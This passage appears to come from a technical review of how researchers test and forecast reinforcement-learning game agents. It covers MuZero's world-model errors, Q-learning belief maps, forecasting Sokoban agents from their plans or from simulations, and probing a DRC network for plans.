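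Each model was most accurate for the agent's play at its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later play, which an agent would need to recognise as good to improve by planning. If a model assigns a mediocre value to a strong way of playing, searching deeper in that model won't help the agent find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different ways of playing to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three games and the mismatch between stages was more pronounced.

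### Search with the learned model and with the true one

Prediction errors matter for planning only if they change which action the search picks. To test whether they do, the researchers ran Monte Carlo tree search with each agent's learned model and again with the real game in its place. They ran both versions with and without guidance from the policy. In the unguided search, which they call free search, every action gets the same probability in the search's score formula, so the search has no initial preference.

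To isolate the world model's contribution, they also replaced the value estimate at each new position. The search instead played random actions inside the model from that position and added up the predicted rewards.

| Game | Learned model, free search | Learned model, guided by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree after some training, but far worse than free search in the real game | Beats the policy alone, given enough simulations |
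| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations but doesn't beat the policy alone |

Even where guided search with the learned model helped, it improved on the policy much less than search in the real game did.

The comparison also points to a second role for the policy, which the researchers suggest is to keep the search among actions for which the model is accurate. If the policy only saved time by pointing to promising actions, as it does in any tree search, free search could catch up by running more simulations. With the learned model, free search did not catch up quickly, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander it lagged further behind guided search than it did in the real game. The researchers checked their explanation on Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps and found that guided search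 stayed closer to the actions the policy favored and had smaller value prediction errors along the lines it explored.

The random play probably makes the learned model look worse than it is in normal use. The search could look ahead up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, far more than the model was trained to predict, and the model predicts the outcomes of random actions badly. Throughout training, the same agents played substantially better with their normal search, which includes value estimates, than with their policies alone. The experiment therefore shows that the world model contributes little by itself, but not that MuZero plans badly.

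Hamrick and colleagues had already found that search helps MuZero mostly during training, where it produces better targets for the policy and more informative games to learn from. In most of their environments, search added little after training. One possible explanation is that the policy had become too good for search to improve. The Delft researchers also speculate that the world model may be useful mainly because learning it helps the networks represent policies and values, and less because searching with it finds better actions.

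### Why the errors are largest for rare actions

The most likely cause is that MuZero's dynamics network learns from sequences the agent has played. If the agent in the example plays "right, right" in one game out of a hundred, the error of 1.60 affects only 1% of the training examples, and the network can reach a low average loss without correcting it.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, calculate how large such a hidden error can be in a simplified setting. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise. The agent's action depends on the state, apart from some random variation with standard deviation σ. They prove that a model can have an average squared error of δ on the agent's own actions and an error of

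δ / σ²

on actions that vary more widely, with a standard deviation of 1. For σ = 0.5 the error on those wider actions is four times as large, and for σ = 0.1 it is a hundred times as large. If σ is zero, the agent always does the same thing in the same state, and the data cannot settle what other actions would do.

The formula describes a possible error that not every model will have, and real games are rarely so simple. But the networks Zhang and colleagues trained followed the same trend. When the agent's actions did not vary, the predictions were accurate for those actions and badly wrong for others. As the variation increased, the errors on other actions fell, and a planner using the model ended up closer to its goals. This fits the Delft finding that the gap between likely and unlikely sequences became clearer late in training, when the agents' play had probably become more predictable.

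Errors of this kind can also last a long time. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) describes how a planner that looks ahead and avoids a state gets no new data from it, so a wrong value there stays wrong. An agent that acted directly on the wrong value would go to an overrated state and discover the error.

### What a good forecast of the chosen line leaves open

In the two-action example, the agent plays "left, left" because the model predicts 1.81 for it and 1.10 for "right, right". But "right, right" is actually worth 2.70, so the incorrect prediction led the agent to choose the worse line. Researchers who unroll only the chosen line and compare it with the real game will miss this mistake. They will find an error of only 0.09 and may conclude that the agent understands its situation.

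Zhu and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model and falls short of the best possible result. The fault may lie with the model or with the rule that turns its predictions into decisions. They construct a family of two-step worlds in which the agent's behaviour and results are the same under both explanations, so watching it for longer can't show which is correct. The model can be exactly right about every action the agent takes, which leaves uncertainty only about its predictions for actions the agent never tries.

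In a game, researchers can do better than watch. They can return to the position, play the rejected move and compare the result with the forecast. Zhu and colleagues also give an inequality that shows how accurate the two forecasts have to be:

real advantage ≥ predicted advantage − error for the chosen line − error for the rejected line

In the example, the predicted advantage of going left is 1.81 − 1.10 = 0.71, and subtracting the two errors gives 0.71 − 0.09 − 1.60 = −0.98. Because the result is negative, the inequality doesn't guarantee that left is better, and left is actually worse by 0.80. If researchers had shown that the error for "right, right" was at most 0.50, the result would have been 0.12, and left would have been the right choice. The answer here depends almost entirely on how accurate the prediction is for the line the agent rejected.

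This also limits what we can learn about MuZero's reasons from its search tree. If the tree shows low values under a rejected move, those values may well be why the agent rejected it. But they may not show that the move was bad, because the forecasts for rejected moves are the ones most likely to be wrong. The agent is still planning, in the sense that it compares predicted consequences, but part of the comparison may only reflect which moves it has practised.

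### Models trained with other losses

The Delft researchers restrict their conclusions to MuZero with its original loss. They suspect that a model trained to reconstruct the screen, or to keep its predicted latent states close to the encoded ones, might generalise better when data are scarce, because these losses give it more to learn from. Their agents were also small, with latent states of 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander, and none of them played a board game. The same measure would be almost uninformative for Go, which gives no reward until the end, so a test for Go would have to compare value estimates instead.

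MuZero's loss does not seem to have the wrong target, at least in games without chance. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* proves that when a world model makes random predictions, the loss includes an extra penalty equal to the variance of the predicted values, so training favours models whose predictions vary too little. Sampling several predictions and subtracting their variance corrects the model's part of the loss, and this clearly improved agents in simulated humanoid tasks. MuZero's model is deterministic, so its loss has no such penalty. Limited data is therefore a more likely cause of the Delft errors than the loss formula.

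Later work on other losses has found related problems, mostly in simulated robots. *Dream-MPC* (2026) includes a test much like the comparison between training stages, on a simulated dog that learns to run. A strong agent chose the actions, and the researchers checked how a weaker agent, TD-MPC2, valued them. Although TD-MPC2's training pulls predicted latent states towards encoded ones, a version trained without its planner predicted about the same low value for every run, however well the strong agent did. A version trained with the planner, which samples many random action sequences, also gave values that were too low, but its errors were much smaller. The researchers attributed the improvement to better exploration. The test concerns value estimates, so it doesn't show how accurate the predicted rewards were.

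Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, directly tested whether models compare alternatives correctly. In each of four tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, they used 256 starting states and ran 300 different action sequences from each, resetting the simulator to the same state every time. They tested four kinds of model, including DreamerV3, which learns partly by reconstructing the screen.

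They split each model's error into two parts. One part is the same for all 300 sequences, as when a model places every outcome 10 cm too far to the left. The other varies between sequences, and it matters more directly for choosing among them. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the varying part improved the ranking of the sequences more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. A model can therefore have a low average error and still rank the sequences incorrectly.

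In a smaller experiment, Min and colleagues used a fifth model, LeWorldModel, to predict how close each sequence would come to the goal, then ranked the sequences by those predictions. In the block-pushing task, the correlation between this ranking and the true one was 0.193. It rose to 0.631 when the model encoded the real outcomes instead of predicting them. In a task with a jointed arm, the same change raised it from 0.464 to 0.975. The prediction step had lost much of the information about which sequence was better. The sequences came from the last round of a planner's search, so many were probably similar and hard to tell apart. None of these models used MuZero's loss either, so we can't tell from this study whether the alternatives are better or worse than MuZero in this respect.

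*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) reports the same weakness in video-prediction models, which learn common combinations of scene and action well but extrapolate poorly to rare ones. Scoring more candidate actions can improve planning, but it also raises the chance that one of them looks good only because the model is wrong about it. The paper's remedies are to give rare actions more weight in training, continue training on the actions that the planner tends to consider, or carry out some untried actions and add the results to the data.

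## Agents that record the outcomes they expect

Anyone can unroll MuZero's world model and read its forecasts, right or wrong. Many game agents have no world model to unroll. A *Q-learning* agent, in its simplest form, has only a table with one number for each pair of state and action. The number, called a Q-value, estimates the total discounted reward that will follow, and the agent plays the action with the highest one. (MuZero's Q, by contrast, is an average that its search computes afresh at every move.)

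In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), Herman Yau, Chris Russell and Simon Hadfield asked what chain of events an agent expected when it chose an action. During training, their agent keeps a second table that records the future states and actions behind each Q-value.

### Why the value alone is not enough

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a Q-value of 3.26 and flying down 3.52. The two values are close, although flying up gives a single large reward at the end and flying down gives a small one at every step.

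Yau and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the outcome an agent expected from its Q-table alone. In their example, an action could lead to either of two states with the same value, and the Q-table doesn't show which one the agent expected. The same kind of tie lets a value-equivalent model predict the wrong state.

### The second table and its update rule

After each move, ordinary Q-learning shifts one entry of the table part of the way towards a new estimate:

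Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that followed, a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there, and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The second table, H, changes at the same moment and in the same way:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a′) − H(s,a) ]

Each H(s,a) is a list with an entry for every state-action pair in the game. 1(s,a) is a list with a 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else, so the second rule adds a visit where the first adds a reward. Yau and colleagues call the resulting list a belief map. They also give a version for Monte Carlo learning, which moves both tables towards what happened only after the game is over.

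Take a game with three states, A, B and C, and only one action in each. The agent goes from A to B to C, and then the game ends. Leaving A earns 0 points, leaving B earns 1 and leaving C earns 4. Both tables start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The record for A then develops like this:

| Games played | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits × rewards | Q(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
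| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.101 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.14 | 4.14 |

In the last row the agent is certain to visit each state once, and later visits count for less because of the discount. Multiplying by the rewards gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.14.

The last two columns agree from the first game on, long before either table is accurate. Yau and colleagues call this property consistency and prove that it holds after every update. If the tables agree before an update, multiplying every term of the second rule by the rewards turns it into the first rule, so the tables still agree afterwards. The proof requires both tables to start at zero and each state-action pair to have one fixed reward. In blackjack, for example, standing sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the state has to include the result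 for each entry to have a single reward.

The identity goes back at least to Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993, which also counts expected discounted visits to future states. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) recovers Q-values with the same multiplication by rewards.

A record can be consistent with the agent's values and still be wrong. A list with 1 visit to A, 4.14 to B and none to C also gives a value of 4.14, and the entry for A could be anything because A earns no reward. In chess or Go, where the only reward comes at the end, every entry for the middle of the game is multiplied by zero, so errors there don't affect the result. The better reason to trust the record is that the agent learns it from the same moves and next actions as the values, with the same learning rate.

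The agent also never consults H when it picks a move, so keeping H doesn't mean that the agent looks ahead. But when the agent uses tables, H is an exact breakdown of the number that decides the move, and most explanations are not that exact.

### What the agent expects and what a simulation predicts

Yau and colleagues tried the method on blackjack, Cart Pole and Taxi, a grid game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They drew the records as heat maps. In Cart Pole, they compared a table-based agent with a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network instead of a table. The DQN's maps were fuzzier. In Taxi, they also compared the maps for two actions to show where the expected routes diverge.

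Most of these maps look like sensible play, so it is unclear what they add to a forward simulation, in which researchers let the trained agent play on from a position and note where it goes. A referee for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, raised this objection and called simulation "a pretty easy thing to do".

The agent's record and a forward simulation can disagree. Suppose that in the three-state game B leads to C only one time in ten, and otherwise the game ends. If the agent has learned from a handful of games that all happened to reach C, its Q-value for A is 4.14 and its record has 0.81 visits to C. A forward simulation would average 0.081 visits to C, for a true value of 0.9 + 0.081 × 4 = 1.22. The simulation is right about the future, but it doesn't show why the agent rated A so highly.

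Yau and colleagues made this comparison with two trained agents, one that had learned well and one that had learned only from a small, fixed replay buffer (a store of past moves and their results). The second agent's belief map did not match its simulated play, so the record revealed an expectation that someone only watching the agent would have missed. They show the mismatch in pictures but do not measure its size.

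The referee replied that this was an engineered case. The conference's meta-reviewer for *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) likewise asked for evidence that agents' expectations differ from reality in realistic settings. The Delft tests of MuZero later provided some of this evidence for world models, whose reward forecasts were worst for actions the agent rarely took. Another referee wanted proof that the maps reflect what drives the agent, such as a test on an agent with a known intention or a successful attempt to change behaviour using a map, but the experiments include neither.

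### Recovering the expectations after training

The record's main practical drawback is that the agent has to keep it from the start of training. Yau and colleagues conclude that no general method can reconstruct it afterwards from the values. But their proof depends on a tie between two states, and when there are no ties, one can sometimes work out the next state.

Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, does this by solving the Q-learning equation for the value of the next state, which is (Q − r)/γ if the game has no randomness and the rewards are known. In the three-state game, the state after A must be worth (4.14 − 0)/0.9 = 4.6. B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and C is worth 4, so the next state is B. The method tolerates some error in the values, but less as states get closer in value. A and C are 0.14 apart, so Adamczyk's formula guarantees the right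 answer only if every Q-value is accurate to within about 0.03.

Ties are common in real games. In a maze with one exit, all squares the same number of steps from the exit have the same value. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using agents that have learned to pursue several goals, since two squares equally far from one goal are often at different distances from another. Its method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the rules of the game and adjusts it until the agent's Q-values for all the goals are consistent under those rules. In Four Rooms, the grid world from the work on value equivalence, one goal was enough to recover the rules almost perfectly. A windy version required four goals, and a version with random teleporting required 20.

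Letcher and colleagues suggest that the recovered model can be seen as one possible belief of the agent about its environment. Such a model, combined with the agent's policy, would also give the expected visits. They prove that for finite games without randomness, a single goal is enough if its rewards are generic, meaning they don't produce ties. A reward for winning at chess is far from generic, because huge numbers of positions are won and therefore tie.

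### Keeping the order of events

A belief map adds up visits over all future steps, so the total may not show when they happen. With γ = 0.9, an entry of 0.81 might mean a visit that is certain to happen two moves from now or a 90% chance of a visit on the next move. The map also merges alternatives. If a taxi takes the northern road half the time and the southern road otherwise, both roads appear at half strength, and the map doesn't show that the taxi takes only one of them on each trip.

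*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) criticizes Yau and colleagues' method over timing, and predicts outcomes separately for each future step. It trains its predictor on an already trained policy, so the agent itself needs no changes. The drawback is that the predictor learns what the policy will lead to, which may differ from the outcomes on which the agent's value estimates were based.

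Towers and colleagues use a network that splits the ordinary Q-value into the expected reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything later. For the drone, the value of flying down splits into 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, and the value of flying up into 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26. In Space Invaders, their agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot an alien.

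These agents didn't have to be trained from scratch, because existing Atari agents served as their teachers. In one set of runs with N = 25, the new agents scored 399 against the teacher's 387 in Breakout and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pacman. But each new agent is a different network from its teacher, so its forecasts may not match what the teacher expected, even if the two play equally well. The method predicts rewards but not the states that produce them, so a user can see when the agent expects points but not how it expects to get them.

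### Larger games and neural networks

The second table, H, gets big quickly. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, which makes 3,000 Q-values and 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million entries in H. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi (2023) let users sort the possible next states into a few groups, then train one extra network per group to estimate the value if the next state is in that group. They tested this on a simulated agent that sends power-supply vehicles to three areas before a possible outage. The extra networks can learn after the agent has finished training. This doesn't contradict the proof about ties, because the networks need the agent's past experience as well as its Q-values.

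A neural network can approximate H, as it can Q, but the two are then no longer guaranteed to be consistent. The proof relies on each update changing only one entry in each table. In a network, an update for one state also changes the outputs for others, and the two networks may change in different ways. Researchers can still multiply the predicted visits by the rewards and compare the result with the Q-value. A large gap means that the map doesn't account for the value, but a small gap proves little, for the reasons given earlier.

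*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) describes an agent that has to use its predictions to choose actions. Lin, Lam and Fern object to forecasts that a network only learns alongside its values, because the agent may not use them. In their design, one network predicts the discounted future total of each chosen feature of the game, and a second computes the Q-value from those predictions alone. In Lunar Lander, the features include the distance to the landing site, the tilt of the craft and the use of each engine. If the agent prefers one action to another, the preference must come from differences between these predictions, and the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributed. However, someone has to choose the features, and the predictions can still be wrong. Like belief maps, the totals also lose the order of events.

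Many researchers prefer not to modify the agent. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to answer questions about an agent's behaviour, uses forward simulation because it doesn't require retraining the agent.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, also leave the agent as it is, but they test its values directly. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They made four versions of each game state they tested, with and without a diamond and with and without the pickaxe. They left out states where the agent had the materials to make a pickaxe, since a diamond would be valuable there even without one. The version with both had the highest value in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. States with a ripe plant, which the agent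 can eat, had a higher value than the same states with an unripe one in 99.31% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

The NeurIPS referee had asked for this kind of intervention, although it changes the game state and not the agent's expectations. It gives good evidence that the value depends on the rule and not just on the sight of a diamond. But a network could produce the same ranking by learning that a diamond and an iron pickaxe together are worth a lot, without representing the walk to the diamond or any other step on the way.

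## Forecasting a Sokoban agent's next moves from its plan or from a simulation

Unlike a belief map, the search tree of an agent that plans with a world model preserves the order of the events the agent expects, because each path through the tree is a sequence of actions. The path the agent favours can serve as a forecast of its next actions, and researchers can check the forecast by letting the agent play on. Chung and colleagues did this with Sokoban agents. They compared the results with those of a second method that doesn't need a plan, in which they ran the agent in a simulated game and recorded what it did.

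They wanted to predict actions early enough for people to intervene, for example to stop a self-driving car that is about to run a red light. They compare the first method to recording an animal's neurons, and the second to watching the animal in an artificial world.

### The four agents

Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan with a world model. MuZero used its usual tree search, with 100 simulations per move. Thinker (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) has no fixed search procedure and has to learn how to use its world model. Before each real move, it makes 19 imagined ones. For each, it chooses an action and whether to continue from the predicted position or return to the real one. The program forces a return after five actions in a row, because predictions further ahead may be unreliable, so Thinker can try about four five-action sequences before each real move.

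Thinker also receives a summary of the lines it has tried, which lists how often it visited each first action and the average and best estimated reward of the lines starting with that action. Only real moves earn a reward, so the agent has to discover that imagining moves is useful. In Sokoban it solved about 95% of levels after 50 million frames of training, compared with 57% for the same learning method without a world model. It also learned to abandon an imagined line once a push had made the level unsolvable.

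The other two agents have no world model. DRC, a design from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), repeats its internal computation several times before each move. IMPALA is a standard method for training a network by reward, and here it was used to train a network that has no memory and chooses each move from the current board alone.

An agent's *inner state* is everything it computes on the way to a move. Chung and colleagues used only a part of it for each agent:

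| Agent | Type | Inner state used for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit planner | The most visited line of its search |
| Thinker | Explicit planner | All the lines it imagined |
| DRC | Implicit planner | The hidden states of its recurrent network |
| IMPALA | Non-planner | The last layer of its convolutional network |

Unlike DeepMind's MuZero, this one uses Thinker's type of world model, which predicts the board as a picture. The researchers made this change to keep the comparison fair, and it let them read MuZero's imagined boards without a decoder.

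### Five actions and a blue square

The researchers trained each agent on 25 million moves, then recorded it playing with its most probable action at every step. They used up to 50,000 recorded moves to train a separate neural network, the forecaster, and another 10,000 moves from different levels to test it. The forecaster received the current board and the action the agent was about to take. One version also received the agent's inner state, and the version without it served as the baseline.

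The first task was to predict the five actions after the current one. A forecast counted as correct only if all five were right, and with four directions there are 1,024 possible five-move sequences. The input included the current action, so predicting it from the plan did not count.

For the second task, the researchers painted a random empty square blue, and the forecaster had to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. The colour had no effect on the game. They scored this task with F1, which combines the share of "yes" forecasts that are right (precision) with the share of real visits that the forecaster catches (recall):

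F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the agent visits the blue square in 100 cases out of 1,000, and the forecaster predicts 80 visits, of which 60 happen. Precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is about 67%. A forecaster that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, but its F1 would be zero because it would correctly predict none of the visits.

### How much the inner state helped

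With 50,000 training moves, the forecaster correctly predicted all five of MuZero's actions 40% of the time from the board alone and 87% of the time when it also had the plan. If the five predictions were equally accurate and independent, accuracy per action would rise from about 83% to 97%. MuZero therefore usually follows its plan, even though it searches again at every move. Thinker's plans helped about as much.

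The gains for DRC and IMPALA were smaller. Chung and colleagues call both moderate in their paper, but in their conference slides they call DRC's moderate and IMPALA's minimal, and say that this order matches how much each type of agent plans. They give two possible explanations for the gains: the hidden states may contain a plan, or they may describe the current board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw picture. A network that has learned to play Sokoban probably encodes which boxes are stuck and which squares the player can reach, and a forecaster with only 50,000 examples would benefit from not having to learn this again.

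IMPALA's result makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. If the researchers are right that IMPALA doesn't plan, any gain from its last layer must come from something other than planning, which could also account for at least part of DRC's gain. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the researchers leave that question to work on the networks' internal mechanisms.

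In the blue-square task, the plans of MuZero and Thinker again helped the forecaster a lot, but the hidden states of DRC and IMPALA didn't help. The researchers suggest that these two agents ignore the blue square because it doesn't affect the reward, whereas a world model can learn to predict everything on the board. This may not be the full explanation, because the forecaster was also given the board, including the blue square, and the next five moves are enough to work out where the player will stand. The hidden states may have carried too little information about those moves, or the forecaster may not have learned to combine that information with the board.

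### Running the agent inside a world model

For the second method, the researchers trained one world model for DRC and another for IMPALA. The agents never used these models to choose their moves. The researchers ran the world model for five steps from the current board, with the agent choosing each action, and gave the forecaster the whole rollout. One rollout was enough because both the agent and the world model were deterministic.

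The forecasts for DRC and IMPALA were now very accurate in both tasks, and better than the plan-based forecasts for MuZero and Thinker. The world models were almost exact, so the agents saw nearly the same boards as in the real game and acted the same way.

Simulation would work equally well on an agent that followed a fixed list of rules, and it easily forecast the moves of IMPALA, the non-planner. Accurate forecasts from a simulation are therefore not evidence that an agent plans. They require a good copy of the game and access to the agent.

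The researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker. At each simulated move, these agents would have to plan several moves further ahead, so the world model would have to stay accurate for about ten moves instead of five. The study therefore compares the plans of two agents with simulations of two others, and some of the difference in results may come from the agents.

### Three ways to make the world model worse

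An almost perfect world model is realistic for Sokoban but not for traffic. Chung and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in three settings where the model was bound to make mistakes:

- The world model was much smaller, so it had less capacity to learn the game.
- The game ignored the agent's action 25% of the time. The world model always predicts a single outcome, so it can't represent this. The chance that five actions in a row all work is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so most five-step simulations would differ from the real game at some point.
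- The picture showed the player up to one step away from its true location. The world model saw only the latest picture and couldn't use earlier ones to work out where the player really was.

Action forecasts generally lost less accuracy when based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker than on simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Each loss is relative to the method's own earlier score, and simulation started higher, so a larger loss does not necessarily mean a worse forecast. The researchers also trained only one agent of each type per setting because of the cost.

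Plans probably held up better partly because search can still work when some predicted boards are wrong. The design of Thinker's world model, which MuZero also used here, helps make this possible. One of the model's two networks predicts boards and rewards. The other predicts values and policies from those boards, but it also receives the real starting board and the list of actions. *Thinker* explains that this second network can learn to ignore the predicted boards if they are unreliable.

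The agents' training is another possible reason. MuZero and Thinker learned to play with the faulty model and could adapt to its mistakes. DRC and IMPALA were trained without it, so a simulated board with a misplaced box or a missing player may be unlike anything in their training. Such a board can lead to an unusual action, which the model then uses to predict the next board.

Even a small mistake in a simulation can change the agent's next action if it concerns something the agent needs. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language models that simulate an online shop. Deleting the product an agent was looking for changed its next action, though most of the page stayed the same. This page scored 0.96 on a standard measure of text similarity, while a page that had lost only irrelevant products scored 0.80.

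One of their simulators predicted 79% of pages exactly. The researchers then had a small language model shop in the simulator and repeated its actions in the real shop. Only 34.5% of the tasks the model could complete directly in the real shop still succeeded. When the researchers trained the simulator further, penalizing predicted pages that changed the probability of the next recorded action, the share rose to 48.3%, while the proportion of pages predicted exactly barely changed. For Sokoban, this suggests checking whether an agent chooses the same action on the predicted board as on the real one, as well as how similar the boards look.

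### Why plans did not clearly help with the blue square

In the three degraded settings, neither method was consistently better at the blue-square task. Chung and colleagues suspect that the faulty world models often failed to predict the visit itself, so knowing the agent's actions didn't help much. An invented example shows how a plan can get the actions right and the visit wrong. The player P stands next to a box B, and there is a wall (#) between the box and the target T:

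```
square:   1   2   3   4   5
          P   B   .   #   T
```

Suppose the agent's world model wrongly predicts that boxes can pass through walls. The agent plans to push right three times, which in the model moves the box to squares 3, 4 and 5. In the real game, the first push moves the box to square 3 and the player to square 2. The second push fails because square 4 is a wall. The failed push leaves the board unchanged, so an agent that always picks its top action and has no memory of the failure makes the same plan and pushes right again.

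The agent has now pushed right three times, as planned, so the action forecast is perfect. But if square 3 is blue, the plan contains a visit that never happens, because the player reaches square 3 in the model but stays on square 2 in the real game. The forecaster also receives the real board as input and might learn to correct for such mistakes, but it can't simply copy the answer from the plan.

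### What a successful forecast leaves open

The example also shows why forecasting accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent understands the game. The agent carries out its plan, so the forecast of its moves is completely accurate, even though the plan is based on a false belief about walls. The accuracy score covers only the agent's moves, not where it expects the box to be or what reward it expects for reaching the target, so researchers have to compare the imagined boards and rewards with the real ones to find the mistake. An agent that plans badly but consistently may even be easier to forecast than a good player that revises its plans.

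For agents without a world model, it is also unclear whether the information behind a forecast influences the agent's choice. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a DRC agent. One probe predicted the direction in which the player would next leave each square, with an F1 of 72%. Editing the activations along the vector this probe had learned changed the agent's action as intended in only 7% of cases. A probe that predicted the boxes' movements had an F1 of 86%, and the same kind of edit worked in 49% of cases. The first probe is useful for forecasting, but the information it uses seems to have little direct effect on the next move.

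A forecast may also stop working when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes two internal models of the world that fit the same observations but lead to different decisions after an outside change to one variable. An observer can't tell from past behaviour which of the two the agent has. Sometimes the observer can still rule out some decisions, which may be enough if those are the dangerous ones. The forecasters in the Sokoban study faced new levels, but the agents and rules were the same as in training, so the forecasters' scores are weak evidence of how well they would predict moves under different rules.

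Researchers can test whether an agent uses its predictions by replacing them and seeing whether its play changes. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports such a test on Agima, a model that proposes an action, generates a picture of the resulting board and continues from that picture. Agima was trained on levels with two boxes. On levels with four boxes, where it saw the real board only once every five moves, it solved 40%. It solved 1% when the researchers replaced its generated pictures with blank ones, and none when they replaced them with the last real board.

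Blank pictures are unlike anything in the agent's training, so part of that drop may just come from the unfamiliar input. The old boards are realistic, but they show the player and boxes where they stood before the imagined moves, so a model that relies on the picture to track them will choose the wrong next action. The test is therefore good evidence that Agima uses the content of its predictions. It doesn't show that Agima compares different futures, because this version imagined only one sequence of moves.

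The researchers also replaced the imagined pictures with correct ones. In Sokoban, success rose only from 40% to 43%, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the choice of moves. In Pacman, it rose from 37% to 81%, which suggests the imagined pictures were the main weakness there.

Another version of Agima learned to imagine and compare complete plans before acting. The researchers tested it on Sokoban levels in which an early mistake makes the puzzle unsolvable, and showed it the real board only at the start. It solved 60% of the two-box levels, compared with 22% for the version that imagined a single line. With three boxes the figures were 48% and 39%, but with four boxes the advantage disappeared, at 24% and 27%.

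## Finding a plan inside a Sokoban agent built without a planner

Researchers could replace Agima's predictions because the model outputs them as images. DRC outputs no images and has no world model, so researchers must first find the plan, if there is one, among thousands of activations before they can run a similar test. Bush and colleagues searched for it with probes. A second team later read plans directly from individual parts of a DRC network and worked out much of how the network forms them.

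### A network that keeps the layout of the board

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a network with a memory that it updates at every step, and a ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid. In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, the grid matches the 8×8 playable board, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is the grid formed by one of these 32 numbers across the whole board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

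The agent has three such layers, stacked, and runs through all of them three times before each move, making nine layer updates in total. Each run is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move. Information mostly spreads one square per update. One shortcut feeds the top layer back into the bottom one at the next tick, and another gives each layer the average and maximum of every channel over the whole board.

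No part of this design is specific to planning. The agent learned only from rewards. It gained 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost a small amount for each move. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

The grid seems to matter. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, the DeepMind paper that introduced DRC, the agent solved 99% of test levels, while a version without a grid in its memory solved 74%. The researchers also made trained agents stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level, which gave them more computation on the same board. DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, but the version without a grid did not improve.

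The DeepMind researchers defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and perform better with extra computing time. DRC did all three, but Bush and colleagues did not accept behaviour alone as proof of planning.

### Two facts about each square

Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them and act on them. To look for plans, the researchers first had to guess what a plan might look like in the activations. A push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, so they guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They defined two facts about each square:

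- *Agent Approach Direction* is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square.
- *Box Push Direction* is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square.

If the event never happens again in that game, the label is "never". In the row below, the player P is about to push the box B onto the target T.

```
square:   1   2   3   4   5
          P   B   .   .   T
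```

The player will push right three times. Box Push Direction is "right" for squares 2, 3 and 4 and "never" for squares 1 and 5. The player will step onto squares 2, 3 and 4 from the left. After the first push, both labels for square 2 change to "never". The labels describe what the agent went on to do, so the researchers can fill them in only once the game is over.

They trained linear probes on about 107,000 positions from 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 other games. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square being labelled. Others also used the numbers for the eight surrounding squares. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw contents of the same squares. The table gives the average of the published F1 scores for the five labels.

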